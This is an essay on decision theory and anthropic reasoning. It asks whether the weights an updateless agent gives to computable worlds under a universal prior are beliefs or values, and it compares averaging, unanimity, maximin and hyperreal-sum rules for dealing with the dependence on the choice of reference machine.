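$$\sum_{p} \big[f(p)\,w(p)\big]\,\frac{U(p,\pi)}{f(p)} = \sum_{p} w(p)\,U(p,\pi)$$

Every policy keeps its value, so the agent chooses exactly as before.

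In the counterfactual mugging between worlds A and B, an agent that weights them equally pays, and one that gives A 128 times B's weight refuses. A third agent also gives A 128 times B's weight, but values a dollar in A at 1/128 of a dollar in B. For each unit of weight on B, paying gains it 10,000 and costs it 128 × 100/128, or 100, so it pays. An observer who saw only its choices in these two worlds could not tell it apart from the first agent.

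The same exchange can offset a change of machine from U to V. If f(p) is the weight of p on V divided by its weight on U, an agent with V's weights and utilities divided by f(p) acts like an agent with U's weights and the original utilities. The exchange even allows equal weights for all computations. A world that had a weight of 2^(−n) gets a weight of 1, and its utilities shrink by a factor of 2^n. The weights then have an infinite total, but the products of weight and utility still have a finite sum. The exchange can't alter a weight of zero, because no positive factor changes it, so an agent that gives non-computable worlds zero weight still differs from one that cares about them.

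An agent's choices thus reveal its weights only if something else determines how utilities compare between worlds. *Probabilities are not the right concept* gives the example of a person who prefers getting one dollar if there is no hyperinflation to getting ten dollars if there is. She may think hyperinflation is unlikely, or she may know that ten dollars would buy almost nothing if it happened. Telling these explanations apart requires a good that is worth the same in both cases.

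One way to define a person's probabilities is through her preferences about chocolate. An event has a probability of 10 per cent for her if she is indifferent between getting a piece of chocolate if the event occurs and getting one with a 10 per cent chance. But this test gives odd results in the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which researchers toss a fair coin, wake a woman once for heads or twice for tails, and erase her memory after each waking. Each time she wakes, she can choose chocolate if the coin landed heads, or chocolate with some probability p. If she values two forgotten chocolates twice as much as one, she is indifferent when p is 1/3. If the second adds nothing for her, she is indifferent when p is about 0.382. By this test, her probability of heads therefore depends on how she values a repeated experience.

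David Matolcsi, who wrote the essay, also tries a test in which a happy planet appears somewhere far away, beyond the influence of anything on Earth. This works for questions about rain or inflation, but not for whether one lives in a simulation, since it is unclear whether the planet would appear inside or outside it. The test fails in a similar way for whole computations, because asking whether a happy planet in A is worth as much as one in B already means asking how much each world counts. Someone who thinks a headache is equally bad in every world can put the whole difference into the weights, while someone who thinks headaches matter less in complicated worlds can put it into the utilities, and both will make the same choices.

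### Dai's step from measure to care

In 2007 Dai argued against the idea of a single objective measure. He wrote that using the universal prior as one would require finding a universal Turing machine uniquely suited to the purpose. He asked, "Why that UTM and not some other?" and added that nobody knew what a justification might look like.

Dai also had a reason to think that an objective measure was unnecessary. UDASSA treats each observer as a random sample from all moments of experience, and sampling requires a distribution. Dai had come to believe that what matters in general is the measure of the outcomes a person's decision affects, not the measure of the moment in which she decides. A person in a moment of very low measure could control outcomes of very high measure. If observers are not treated as random samples, the measures of outcomes can indicate how much a person cares about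 them, and they can differ from one person to another. Dai later wrote in a comment on *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* that UDASSA had been his main approach to reasoning about observers until he gave it up for updateless decision theory.

*What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, written two years after the 2007 argument, raises a difficulty with each possible meaning of a weight. If only one world is real, people have no information about the process that selected it. They would also have to be very lucky to be alive, since most possible worlds are lifeless. If all worlds are real and a weight is the probability that a person is in a given world, she has no reason to favour one world over another before observing anything, yet the weights can't all be equal. If some worlds are more real than others, it seems arbitrary which ones those are.

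One could answer that nobody starts from complete ignorance, because evolution has built useful information into human genes. Dai replied that this doesn't solve the problem, because people can trust such an inherited prior to the extent that evolution resembles learning from evidence, and that process would also need a starting point.

Treating the weights as part of the agent's values also leaves them arbitrary, but Dai thought this might matter less, because people are "allowed" to have arbitrary values. He also described the step less favourably, as adding one more hard problem to the pile called "values", where it might never be solved.

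### Caring more about simple worlds

Scott Garrabrant defended a version of this view in 2014. He believed that all mathematical structures exist and that none exists more than another. In his dialogue explaining this, a speaker learns that creatures in a simulation of the Game of Life have developed a civilisation and are trying to stop a doomsday device. He still hopes they survive after hearing that researchers have cancelled the simulation, because the rules of their world determine what happens to them whether or not anyone runs the program. He then learns that their world actually follows different rules, which take millions of bits to describe. He still hopes they survive, "but not nearly as much".

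This speaker weights each world by its simplicity because he finds simple worlds more important and more beautiful. He doesn't need a prior that makes simple worlds more probable, yet he makes the same decisions as someone who believes simple worlds are more likely to be real. *I like simplicity but not that much* (2014), a reply by a writer known as Benja, attributes a similar view to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

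Critics accused Garrabrant of being unfair to people in complicated worlds, because he gives a world about a millionth as much weight as one whose program is 20 bits shorter. He answered that there are infinitely many worlds of both kinds. One can match a million simple worlds to each complicated one, or the reverse, so there is no fact about which group is larger and no neutral standard of fairness. He said that a measure based on program length was the closest he could get to measuring all worlds equally.

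One can make sense of that claim by giving equal weight to every infinite tape of zeros and ones, as the coin tosses that define the universal prior do. But a machine has to read the tapes, and half of them produce world B when the machine is V. Someone who gives equal weight to V's tapes is as fair as Garrabrant by this standard, and cares about B as much as everything else combined.

Benja doubted that people favor simple worlds as strongly as the universal prior requires. In Benja's thought experiment, a voice from the sky tells everyone on Earth that all mathematical structures exist equally. A world with ordinary laws plus the announcement might take 300 more bits to describe than one without it, which would reduce its weight by a factor of 2^300. Benja considered a plan of acting as though some worlds might be more real than others until such a voice speaks, and only then acting on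 Garrabrant's view. If Garrabrant's view is right, the plan is silly by his weights, because it gives up value in the ordinary world to do well in one that hardly counts. Benja still thought it was a rather good plan, and for someone who regards the weights as values, such an intuition is a reason to change them.

### The obelisk race

Matolcsi rejects the realist reading, on which weights measure how real each moment is. He illustrates one of its problems with a race between civilisations. If moments with short descriptions are more real, a civilisation in a universe full of aliens has by default only a tiny share of the universe's reality. But if its people build a golden obelisk larger than any other in the universe, a short program can pick them out as those with the largest obelisk. A party they hold around it is then far more real than their lives were before. If the description of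 their location falls from 200 bits to 40, the party is 2^160 times as real.

The aliens would respond with larger obelisks, until every civilisation had used most of its resources on a contest that creates nothing. Agreements could limit the race, but Matolcsi expects that some civilisations would break them. He treats the obelisks as a joke and thinks civilisations would more likely compete over a computation that is easy to describe but needs vast resources, such as finding extremely late digits of π. In another of his examples, people write a long program for an ideal world that contains copies of their minds, and print the text all over the galaxies. The program can then be described briefly as "the most common text in the universe", so the ideal world becomes much more real even though nobody runs the program.

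A realist civilisation would also need to know the reference machine before it started building, since the machine determines whether landmarks or coordinates give the shorter description. It could not identify the machine by experiment, and if it guessed wrong, it would waste its resources.

This is part of Matolcsi's broader complaint that people could never observe how real anything is. If the far side of his room were much less real than the near side, he would notice nothing when he walked across. He also rejects the inference that his present moment is probably quite real. Someone in a barely real moment whose choices affect very real ones should make good decisions too, and she would make bad ones if she assumed that her own moment was very real. Finally, he argues that even if degrees of reality exist, each person still has to decide whether to care more about the more real worlds.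 He therefore drops degrees of reality and keeps only how much each person cares about each world.

### A weighted set of distributions

*An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (Matolcsi, 2026) develops this into a proposal called Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care. Matolcsi disagrees with Garrabrant about what to care about. Mathematical simplicity appeals to him, but so do many other things. For instance, one could rank worlds by how dramatic they are and give a weight of 1/2 to the most dramatic, 1/4 to the next, and so on. He finds this about as compelling as weighting worlds by simplicity, which he thinks accounts for only about 0.1 per cent of what he cares about.

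His utility function is a weighted set of distributions over worlds and moments. One distribution might cover all points in the history of our universe, with a discount of 1 per cent for every billion years after the Big Bang. If it has a weight of 2 per cent, filling the whole universe with joy would achieve 2 per cent of everything he wants. Raising the joyful share of that distribution from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent would achieve 0.002 per cent. The score for each distribution has an upper limit, so if astronomers found a hundred times as many stars, this distribution would still count for 2 per cent. The limit also stops a distribution with a tiny weight from dominating every decision through an infinite reward.

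Matolcsi argues that committing in advance to mathematically simple worlds is a kind of cheating. If a voice from a burning bush announced that this is the most just and merciful of all worlds, and convincingly explained why it contains evil, it would be strange to ignore the voice because one had already decided to care only about simple worlds. He suspects that such a prior appeals to people because they have already seen physics succeed. He thinks they should instead start with a broader set of concerns and let the evidence narrow down which of these they can act on.

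Matolcsi places 0.1 per cent of his caring on simple worlds for their own sake. For any other kind of world, he allows at most a 0.1 per cent chance that the best way to help it is through a world that looks as simple as ours, and he divides that by four because such a scenario is unnatural. All the other kinds together then account for 0.999 × 0.001 × 1/4, or about 0.025 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for the simple worlds, so they make up a fifth of his total influence. He lowers this to a tenth because he seems to live at a crucial time in history, which matters more if the world is what it appears to be. He then lowers it to 1 per cent because he has almost no idea how to help a world run by a hidden deity. Apart from perhaps calling one's grandparents a little more often, he advises acting almost entirely for the naturalistic worlds.

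These steps fit the updateless rule, because the dramatic worlds keep their weight even though he can hardly affect them. But the steps do little about the choice of machine. The distributions that now have 99 per cent of his influence include ones that give more weight to universes with short laws, and the length of a law depends on the language. If A has 128 times the weight of B in one of these distributions, dividing both weights by a thousand leaves the ratio at 128. Other distributions can reduce the effect if he can influence them too. If A has 128 units and B has 1 in the distribution based on program length, and another distribution he cares about adds 10 units to each, the ratio falls to 138 to 11, or about 12.5. An agent facing the mugging at 100 to 1 now pays, but only because somebody decided that the second distribution should get those units.

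Matolcsi makes such decisions openly. In one of his examples, scientists find two physical theories equally convincing. Both imply a million worlds, one for each value of a physical constant, but all of them can support life on the first theory and only one can on the second. Counting observers gives the second theory odds of one in a million, which seems far too low to him. He therefore gives some separate weight to making life go well in the inhabited world of the second theory. With the numbers he chooses, and assuming he can only affect distributions limited to inhabited worlds, the second theory accounts for 8.3 per cent of his influence. He says that the numbers are made up and that the conclusion sounds about right. The weights can't be evidence for this conclusion because they follow from his judgment that it is right.

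Matolcsi deals with obelisks the same way. Whatever distributions he eventually settles on will have a "no shenanigans" clause, so building monuments or printing equations will not change how much he cares. A realist could not add such a clause, because people can't make exceptions to a fact about which moments are real. Adding it means that Matolcsi no longer has a formula that someone else could apply.

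### Bigfoot as a matter of taste

If weights are values, it is hard to say what Matolcsi's friend gets wrong when he gives even odds that Bigfoot is in the next room. The friend may simply care as much about the worlds with Bigfoot next door as about all the others. Matolcsi didn't want to treat those odds as a matter of taste, like a preference for chocolate over vanilla ice cream.

Often we can say that he has misdescribed himself. If he had given even odds to Bigfoot being in each of the last 1,000 rooms he entered, each empty room would have halved the part of his concerns that he could still affect, leaving 2^(−1,000) of the original. Very few people live as if that were true. If he walked into all those rooms without hesitation, his behaviour suggests that his real weights on Bigfoot are tiny and that his 50 per cent is a mistake by his own standards.

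The argument fails if he cares especially about this room at this moment, as someone with the contrived machine would. Matolcsi considers a similar person, who cares only about worlds with a teapot floating in the asteroid belt. He would advise her to think more about philosophy, meditate a little, and play with a toddler while asking herself whether any of it depends on the teapot. If she still cared only about those worlds afterward, he says he could not argue with her.

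For ordinary questions he keeps using probabilities, assuming that the world is material and not a simulation. This assumption doesn't refute the friend, because the two of them disagree about how to weight the material worlds. A large ape in the next room would break no law of physics, so the odds of finding one still depend on those weights.

### Wishful thinking

A reader of Dai's 2009 essay raised a related worry. If no fact determines which worlds count, he wrote, creationists and atheists differ only in taste, and it would be far more pleasant to adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, under which everything turns out as he would like.

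Dai answered that thinking something doesn't make it true on his view either, because a person's preferences determine the best decision and she can still get it wrong. She doesn't adopt the wishful prior because she also cares about other worlds and wants to make decisions that improve them. For the same reason, she doesn't change her utility function to assign infinite utility to everything. Dai also proposed asking yourself whether you would spend your savings on lottery tickets if someone gave you a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real. If not, he suggested, you may already care more about simple worlds.

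An agent's desire to win belongs in her utility function, while caring only about the worlds in which she wins belongs in her weights. Suppose a ticket costs $1 and pays $1 million in a ten-millionth of all worlds by weight. If the buyer measures utility in dollars, buying it is worth about −$0.90, however much she would enjoy winning. If she instead gave half of her weight to the worlds in which she wins, the ticket would be worth almost $500,000. She would still be a dollar poorer in the other worlds, but under the new weights that would hardly matter. Judged by her present weights, however, adopting the new ones would just lose her money, so an agent with settled values has no motive to do it.

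The reader wasn't fully satisfied. When he was younger, he had tried wishing for things, and it hadn't worked. He took this as evidence that he lived in a particular simple world and would continue to. But his memories are equally consistent with a world in which wishes start to work tomorrow, so they don't determine how much weight that world should have.

### Expecting what one cares about

If weights are values, what a person expects to happen seems to depend on what she wants. Garrabrant accepts something close to this. He cares more about what he does in the cases where he observes simple things, so he prepares for simple things to happen, and he sees no further difference between preparing and expecting. Matolcsi agrees that anticipating an event means spending time on its consequences, which is a bet that proves useful if the event occurs. For him, being surprised means being in a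 situation one didn't plan for.

Benja describes a world with our laws of physics in which somebody intervened long ago so that orchids never evolved. Its scientists would do the same experiments as ours, find the same simple laws, and conclude that those laws had produced their world. They would be wrong, because the laws alone produce a world with orchids. We can't rule out a similar intervention in our own past. If no world is more real than another, Benja argues, there are so many altered worlds that a given person probably lives in one. A follower of Garrabrant's view still acts as if she were in the unaltered world, because her actions matter most to her there.

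This works for decisions, and it is hard to construct a choice in which preparing for an event and expecting it would lead to different actions. But it leaves out that a person facing surgery wants to know whether it will hurt, not only which outcome to plan for. Holders of the care view can answer that some of her future selves will be in pain and others won't, and that there is nothing more for her to know, but many people will feel that this doesn't answer the question.

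### Can anyone criticise a prior?

In an exchange with Garrabrant under Benja's reply, one critic argued that any theory can be saved this way. Someone who believes in a teapot orbiting between Mars and Jupiter could say that in a large enough universe infinitely many of his copies live near such a teapot, and that those are the copies he cares about. Garrabrant conceded that there is no objective difference between this and his own view. He compared it to morality. He has no neutral proof that killing is bad, but he still thinks it is, and he would not say that his thinking so makes it bad.

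The critic then imagined physicists who disagree about which simplicity prior to use and therefore predict different results for an experiment in a giant collider. If priors are values, the experiment can't settle their disagreement. Those who prepared for the wrong result can say they never made a prediction and turned out to be in a more complicated world than the ones they care most about.

This is a real drawback, although realism shares some of it. People who hold two different universal priors as beliefs can also keep disagreeing after a single experiment, because each prior can accommodate either result. In the long run their predictions converge, and so do the preparations of people who hold the same two priors as values, since the mathematics is the same. On the care view, however, we can no longer say that the losers were mistaken at the start.

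An agent's weights can still be criticized when they are treated as part of its values. In a comment on Benja's post, Dai noted that a human brain holds a finite amount of information, so a person's distribution of care can't differ too much from some universal prior. If a program of k bits can compute the person's weights, the prior gives every world at least roughly 2^(−k) of the weight that she does. An agent with that prior may therefore look fairly reasonable to her "even though it's actually using the wrong values from our perspective". The agent may still decide differently than she would, since a k of seven is enough to reverse the decision in the mugging. Dai's remark also means that a designer who treats weights as values isn't free to pick any convenient machine, because an agent with the wrong machine would be mistaken about what people care about, much as if it had the wrong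 view of how bad pain is.

### The realist's case

Realists can say that their view explains why people find themselves in an orderly world, while the care view is only consistent with it. *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence* treats each person as a random draw from all possible conscious beings. The draw can't be uniform, so the essay proposes that simpler mathematical objects exist more. People should therefore expect the order they observe. Garrabrant replies that calling an orderly world unlikely already presupposes a measure, which blocks the demand for an explanation but doesn't provide one.

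However, the realist's explanation is weaker than it looks unless the realist specifies a universal Turing machine. A comment on *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* observes that the additive constant between languages is large enough to make the theory fit almost any laws of physics. If people had discovered very different laws, a realist could have chosen a language in which those laws had a short description.

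Quantum mechanics offers a better precedent. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe. In *Understanding Deutsch’s Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that a person who accepts this has nothing to be uncertain about before a measurement, but that she should care about all her future branches. Greaves interprets the probabilities as how much she cares about each one. David Deutsch and David Wallace had argued that a rational person's betting odds must follow the Born rule, the standard formula for quantum probabilities. If that argument works, reason alone can determine how much to care about each branch, so weights can represent how much an agent cares without being a matter of taste.

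A similar argument for computations would be a major success for the realist, or anyone who thinks some caring measures are correct. But the quantum argument starts from the mathematical structure of a single physical theory, which already gives each branch a size. Computations have no such size until someone chooses a machine. Müller used permutations to show that symmetry does not supply one either.

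Garrabrant said that if someone proved there was an objective measure, he would adopt it in place of his own weights. His critic took this as a sign that he doesn't really value simplicity, and predicted that after such a proof he would happily go back to valuing every world equally, with only the objective measure to weight them. Someone who values her children more than strangers would not stop because she learned a fact about physics. Garrabrant's willingness to defer suggests that his weights are a substitute for a belief he thinks nobody can have.

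### Removed or renamed

Describing the weights as values rather than beliefs doesn't change an agent's choice in the mugging, which still depends on the universal machine. It does change what the agent has to justify. Every computable set of positive weights with a finite total corresponds to some universal machine. The agent can therefore start with the worlds it cares about and treat the machine as a way of writing its preferences down, without having to prefer one programming language to another, which hardly anyone does.

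However, people don't have such weights ready. Most could not say whether A matters to them 50 or 128 times as much as B. Ordinary values are also unsettled, though probably less so. Few people could say how many headaches are as bad as one death, but the plausible answers probably don't span 225 digits, as the limit on the disagreement between binary lambda calculus and combinatory logic does. People also have reasons to draw on when they think about headaches. It is hard to see what reasons they could use to weigh two worlds that contain equally good lives, when one merely has a longer program in some language.

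Matolcsi leaves most of the question to a future period of long reflection, with help from trusted advisers, and recommends keeping options open until then. Delay can make sense even if the weights are part of a person's values. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to conclude that A and B count the same or that A counts 128 times as much. For each unit of weight on B, a policy of paying is worth 9,900 in the first case and −2,800 in the second, an average of 3,550. If she could learn the answer first, she would pay only in the first case, for an average of 4,950, so the answer is worth up to 1,400 to her. She therefore has the same motive to investigate as a realist who is looking for the correct measure.

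But those figures keep B's weight at one unit in both cases. If A's weight stays at one unit instead, the answer is worth only about 11. A realist can fix the scale by requiring the degrees of reality to add up to 1. Someone who is unsure of her own values has to decide how to compare possible sets of values, whose weights may not add up to the same total.

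## Deciding with many machines, or with no measure

A person who can't choose between two reference machines could use both, whether she regards the weights as beliefs or as values. She might average the two sets of weights, act only when both lead to the same choice, or judge each policy by whichever machine gives it the lower value. She could also drop the weights and add up the value of what happens in every computation, using numbers that distinguish one infinite total from another.

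### Averaging over all machines

In the mugging, worlds A and B each have one unit of weight on U, while on V world A has 128 units and B has one. If an agent gives V a share t of its trust and U the rest, A's average weight is 1 + 127t and B's is 1. The agent pays if A's average weight is below 100, which means t is below about 78 per cent. Averaging replaces the choice between U and V with a choice of t.

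Averaging over every universal machine does not by itself make a prior more neutral. Young proved in August 2026 that if each machine gets a positive share and a program can approximate the shares from below, the possible averages are exactly the universal priors of single machines. Even the prior of the machine with Bigfoot built in is therefore an average over all universal machines.

If U has a 1 per cent share in the average, every hypothesis gets at least a hundredth of the weight that U gives it, so none has zero weight. By the theorem of Wood and colleagues, the average is therefore the prior of some universal machine.

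For the converse, let ξ be any machine's prior and let c be any average over all machines. Programs can approximate c from below, so c is itself one of the hypotheses in ξ and has a positive weight there. Now take a small amount δ of that weight out of ξ and rescale the rest. Every hypothesis still has a positive weight, so the result is the prior ξ′ of another machine, and

$$\xi = (1-\delta)\,\xi' + \delta\, c$$

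The right-hand side is an average over all machines, because c already includes all of them, but nearly all the trust goes to one machine and the others share the tiny remainder. Someone who starts from the Bigfoot machine could therefore truthfully claim to have averaged over all universal machines.

No algorithm can list all and only the universal machines, since none can decide in general whether a machine is universal. Young showed that this doesn't matter, because adding other machines to the list leaves the class of priors unchanged. Adding a further level, with a prior over ways of averaging, doesn't help either, since the result is still an average of universal priors. Giving simpler machines larger shares, which seems natural, requires choosing a language in which to measure their simplicity.

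The shares matter as little for prediction as the original weights did. If the machine that generated a dataset has a share of one in a million, Young's bound limits the average's extra logarithmic loss to about 20 bits, however large the dataset. No such bound protects an agent in the mugging, where changing t from 77 to 79 per cent reverses the agent's choice.

### Counting only what all machines share

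Instead of averaging, one can ignore any result that depends on the machine, as specialists in Kolmogorov complexity usually do. In *Realism about the external world*, Markus Müller defends a theory that makes this a rule, and the philosopher Kelvin McQueen criticises it. Müller describes an observer at a given moment as a string of bits, and uses a normalised version of the universal prior to calculate the chance of each possible next bit given that string. Because these chances vary with the machine, he accepts only statistical claims that hold on every universal machine. One such claim is that after a long enough run of 1s, the next bit will almost certainly be another 1.

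Müller adds that the machine must stay fixed as the string grows. Otherwise hardly any claim would hold, since some machine predicts almost any given next bit. He compares his rule to perturbation theory, whose results hold when some quantity, such as the strength of an interaction, is small. Physicists have no exact definition of "small" but know from practice how to use the theory. McQueen objects that Müller's theory leaves unclear what its chances are chances of, and he disputes its treatment of Boltzmann brains, but neither objection concerns the choice of machine.

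The comparison works for prediction because an observer's string can keep growing. In the mugging nothing grows, and the agent has to answer now.

The closest equivalent for decisions is a unanimity rule, under which an agent prefers one policy to another only if the first has a higher value under every admissible machine's weights. The agent's preferences therefore depend on which machines are admissible.

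### If every universal machine is admissible

Suppose that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that policy π does better than policy ρ in every world except q, where ρ does better by an amount d. Build a machine that reads k bits and outputs q unless they are all ones, in which case it runs U on the rest of its input. This machine is universal. It gives q a weight of at least 1 − 2^(−k), which leaves at most 2^(−k) for all other worlds together. By its weights, the value of ρ exceeds the value of π by at least

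$$(1-2^{-k})\,d - 2^{-k}$$

This is positive if 2^k is greater than 1 + 1/d. When d is 0.01, seven bits are enough.

If all universal machines are admissible, they can unanimously favour a policy π over a rival ρ only if π does at least as well as ρ in every world. Every policy is Pareto optimal for agents like AIXI, so the unanimity rule excludes none of them.

The rule doesn't favour taking the medicine over refusing it, even after the trial, because some universal machine gives nearly all the weight to a world in which the medicine starts to harm everyone once the trial ends.

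*Should you go with your best guess?*, an essay against precise probabilities, discusses a milder version of this problem. If a person's estimates of her effects on the far future are severely indeterminate, she may have no reason to consider most interventions good, bad, or exactly neutral in expectation. Many people could accept that about the far future, but if we allow every machine, it would also be true of taking a dose of medicine tomorrow.

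### A limited set of machines

The obvious repair is to admit fewer machines, for example only those that give each world a weight within a factor of 2^c of its weight on U. As before, an action is certain to keep its support if, on U, its weighted gains are more than 2^(2c) times its weighted losses.

If A and B have equal weight on U, the gains from paying in the mugging are 100 times the losses. With c = 3, the required ratio is 64, so every admissible machine favours paying. With c = 4, the required ratio is 256, so the machines disagree if the set includes some that use the full range. They would still disagree if Omega doubled the prize to 20,000.

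The agent must pay or refuse even when the machines rank the two options differently. If it treats both as acceptable in such cases, a series of trades can leave it worse off. Suppose it holds a contract to pay 100 in A for a prize of 20,000 in B. It may give up this contract and then accept another with a prize of only 10,000. The machines rank the options differently at each exchange, but they all rank the final contract below the original. An updateless agent that knows about both offers avoids this loss because it compares whole plans, and every machine ranks keeping the first contract above making both exchanges. It still has no basis for choosing between the first contract and no contract.

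The verdicts also depend on which machine is at the centre of the set. If A's program is 20 bits shorter than B's on the central machine, the losses from paying are about 10,000 times the gains there, so with c = 3 refusing is better on every machine in the set. Two agents that use the same rule and the same c can therefore reach opposite verdicts, each unanimous within its own set, because they start from different machines. Requiring only that the machines simulate one another easily would still leave a starting point to choose, since by Müller's permutation argument any such group has equally good counterparts that give more weight to different worlds.

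A limited set of machines is still useful to someone who has a rough idea of which ones are reasonable. It shows which decisions don't depend on the details and leaves the others open.

### Planning for the worst machine

The maximin rule always gives a ranking, though it may contain ties. For a set S of machines, it selects the policy with the best worst-case value:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{M \in S} \sum_{p} w_M(p)\, U(p,\pi)$$

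Suppose S contains only U and V. For each unit of weight on B, paying is worth 9,900 on U and −2,800 on V, while refusing is worth 0 on both. The agent judges each policy by its lowest value on any machine in S, however little it trusts that machine, so it refuses. If V put only 64 units of weight on A, paying would be worth 3,600 on V and the agent would pay.

A related rule minimises the largest regret, where regret is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one available on a given machine. Paying has a regret of 2,800 on V, and refusing has a regret of 9,900 on U, so this rule recommends paying. The two rules recommend opposite policies when U and V are in the set, so the agent must choose a rule as well as a set.

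If S contains every universal machine and utilities are bounded, the maximin value of a policy is the utility of its worst world, because some machine gives that world nearly all the weight. Some computable worlds are as bad as possible whatever the agent does, so every policy has the same maximin value.

Worst-case reasoning can also apply to a single machine. A universal prior loses probability when programs stop producing output. *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* proposes that such a program has only stopped making predictions, and that the world may continue. The missing probability could then belong to any continuation, so one machine gives a set of priors.

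A cautious agent would assign the missing probability to the lowest possible rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this agrees with AIXI's convention of counting every reward after the end of the output as 0. It also removes one arbitrary choice, the zero point of the reward scale. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, subtracting 3 from the rewards made the agent switch to the action that risked ending the interaction. Under the cautious rule, the worst possible reward also falls by 3, so the safe action remains better. The weights on the programs still depend on the chosen machine.

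### Worst cases about computations

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel combine worst-case planning with a prior. In their theory, a hypothesis can contain many probability distributions. The agent judges a policy by the worst distribution within each hypothesis, then averages over the hypotheses. A hypothesis can limit how bad things may get, so the agent doesn't have to plan for the worst conceivable world.

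Each hypothesis describes the outputs of programs and the state of the physical world. Kosoy and Appel derive from this which computations the world runs. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1 and the agent doesn't know which. A lamp is lit with 90 per cent probability if the output is 1 and 30 per cent if it is 0. The lamp then carries information about the output, and in their theory the world runs the program with a probability of at least 0.6, the difference between the two probabilities. The agent can find itself in a world by checking whether the world runs its own source code, so a hypothesis needs no extra bits for a pointer to the agent. This removes one of the ways the choice of machine affected UDASSA.

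Kosoy and Appel reject the plain updateless rule. They think it unfairly makes an agent responsible for copies with fake memories, and that an agent can't learn unless it trusts its memory. Their agent takes responsibility for what it does after a history only if the world has also run it on every earlier step of that history. If world B in the mugging runs the agent's algorithm only on its final input, with invented memories, the agent would not be responsible for what it does in B.

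The theory also doesn't allow an agent to count running more computations as a loss. For a selfish agent, death is therefore the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of itself never makes things worse. Kosoy and Appel find this odd and are unsure how to interpret it.

The prior over hypotheses again depends on a choice of language. Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior, but leave finding a natural equivalent of Solomonoff's prior for such hypotheses to future work. Worst-case planning removes the need for precise weights within a hypothesis, but the agent still needs them to compare hypotheses.

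### Adding up every world

Elias Schmied's short online essay *PSA* (2026) suggests a more radical solution, which is to use no measure at all and add up everything that matters across all possible realities. Schmied dislikes simplicity priors partly because they depend on an arbitrary machine, and he finds caring measures unmotivated. The usual objection to adding everything up is that the total is infinite whatever anyone does. He replies that this is a problem only in number systems where infinity plus one equals infinity.

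Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, had shown how to represent infinite sums with a different kind of number, the hyperreals. He represents each sum by the list of its running totals. For 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., the totals are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and this list stands for an infinite number, ω. The sum 2 + 2 + 2 + ... is 2ω. If the first term of the original sum changes from 1 to 0, the total falls to ω − 1. An agent can therefore change an infinite total by exactly one unit, as Schmied's proposal requires.

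Sums whose running totals swing back and forth are harder to evaluate. For 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ..., the running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, .... The sum is ω/2 + 1/2 if the odd positions in this list count, and −ω/2 if the even ones do. An ultrafilter is a rule that consistently settles which positions count, but there are many ultrafilters, and Marginal Revolution's *On infinite ethics* (2026) notes that the choice between them is underdetermined.

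Ord considers responses much like those available to someone with too many machines. He could pick one ultrafilter or average over them. Averaging would give 1/4 for this sum, if someone could define a suitable average. He prefers to accept only claims that are true on every ultrafilter. Under this rule, one stream of benefits is better than another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead, which leaves some pairs unranked. Ord cites proofs that any ranking which respects every individual improvement and ignores finite reorderings must either be incomplete or depend on the axiom of choice.

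### The order of the sum

Reordering finitely many terms never changes a hyperreal sum, but reordering infinitely many can. The earlier action, which gains one unit in each odd-numbered computation and loses one in each even-numbered one, is worth 1 or 0 when the computations are listed in numerical order, depending on the ultrafilter. If the list instead takes two odd numbers for every even one, each group of three terms adds 1, and the action has an infinite positive value of about ω/3. If it takes two even numbers for every odd one, the action has an infinite negative value of about −ω/3.

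Schmied argues in *A personal update on infinite ethics* that this dependence is a consequence of abandoning ordinary infinity. Rearranging an infinite list means pairing its members with one another, and such pairings also make infinity plus one equal to infinity. Anyone who rejects them as a test of size should expect rearrangements to matter.

A reader of that essay replied with two streams, 1, −1, 2, −2, ... and −1, 1, −2, 2, .... On an ultrafilter that counts the even positions, both streams sum to 0. Putting a 0 in front of each makes the first worth ω/2 and the second −ω/2. An agent that summed over computations this way could therefore reverse its preference, or go from indifference to an infinite preference, because the list began with one more computation that it couldn't affect. Under the weighted rule, computations the agent can't affect never change its preferences.

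For benefits spread over time, the order of events is a natural order for adding them up. Benefits spread over space are harder to order, because the sum needs a starting point and physics doesn't provide one. Ord sees no way to apply his method to a set of people who aren't arranged in time or space. The set of all computations has the same problem, since separate computations share neither a time nor a space.

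Schmied concedes that the only principled order may come from a universal Turing machine. Suppose that someone lists all strings of bits by length, runs each on a machine that ignores any bits left over after the program, and adds up the results one length at a time. If A's program has 300 bits and B's has 307, then among strings of 400 bits, 2^100 begin with A's program and 2^93 begin with B's. A occurs 128 times as often as B, which is the ratio of their weights under the universal prior. Leaving aside longer programs for the same worlds, the strings of length n contribute

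$$10{,}000 \cdot 2^{\,n-307} - 100 \cdot 2^{\,n-300} = -2{,}800 \cdot 2^{\,n-307}$$

to the value of paying in the mugging. The total is infinitely negative, so the agent refuses. On a machine where both programs have 300 bits, every length contributes a positive amount and the agent pays. Schmied had hoped that his sum might recover some kind of simplicity prior. In this order it does, and the result depends on the machine just as before.

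One could instead accept only verdicts that hold whatever order the worlds are added in. If an action loses 100 in one world and gains 1 in each of infinitely many others, its running total eventually rises above zero and stays there in any order. Weighting the worlds by a universal machine would not always give this verdict, because some machines give the one bad world nearly all the weight. But almost every real action has infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones across all computations. If each effect is at least some fixed size, one order makes the action infinitely good and another makes it infinitely bad, so this rule gives no verdict.
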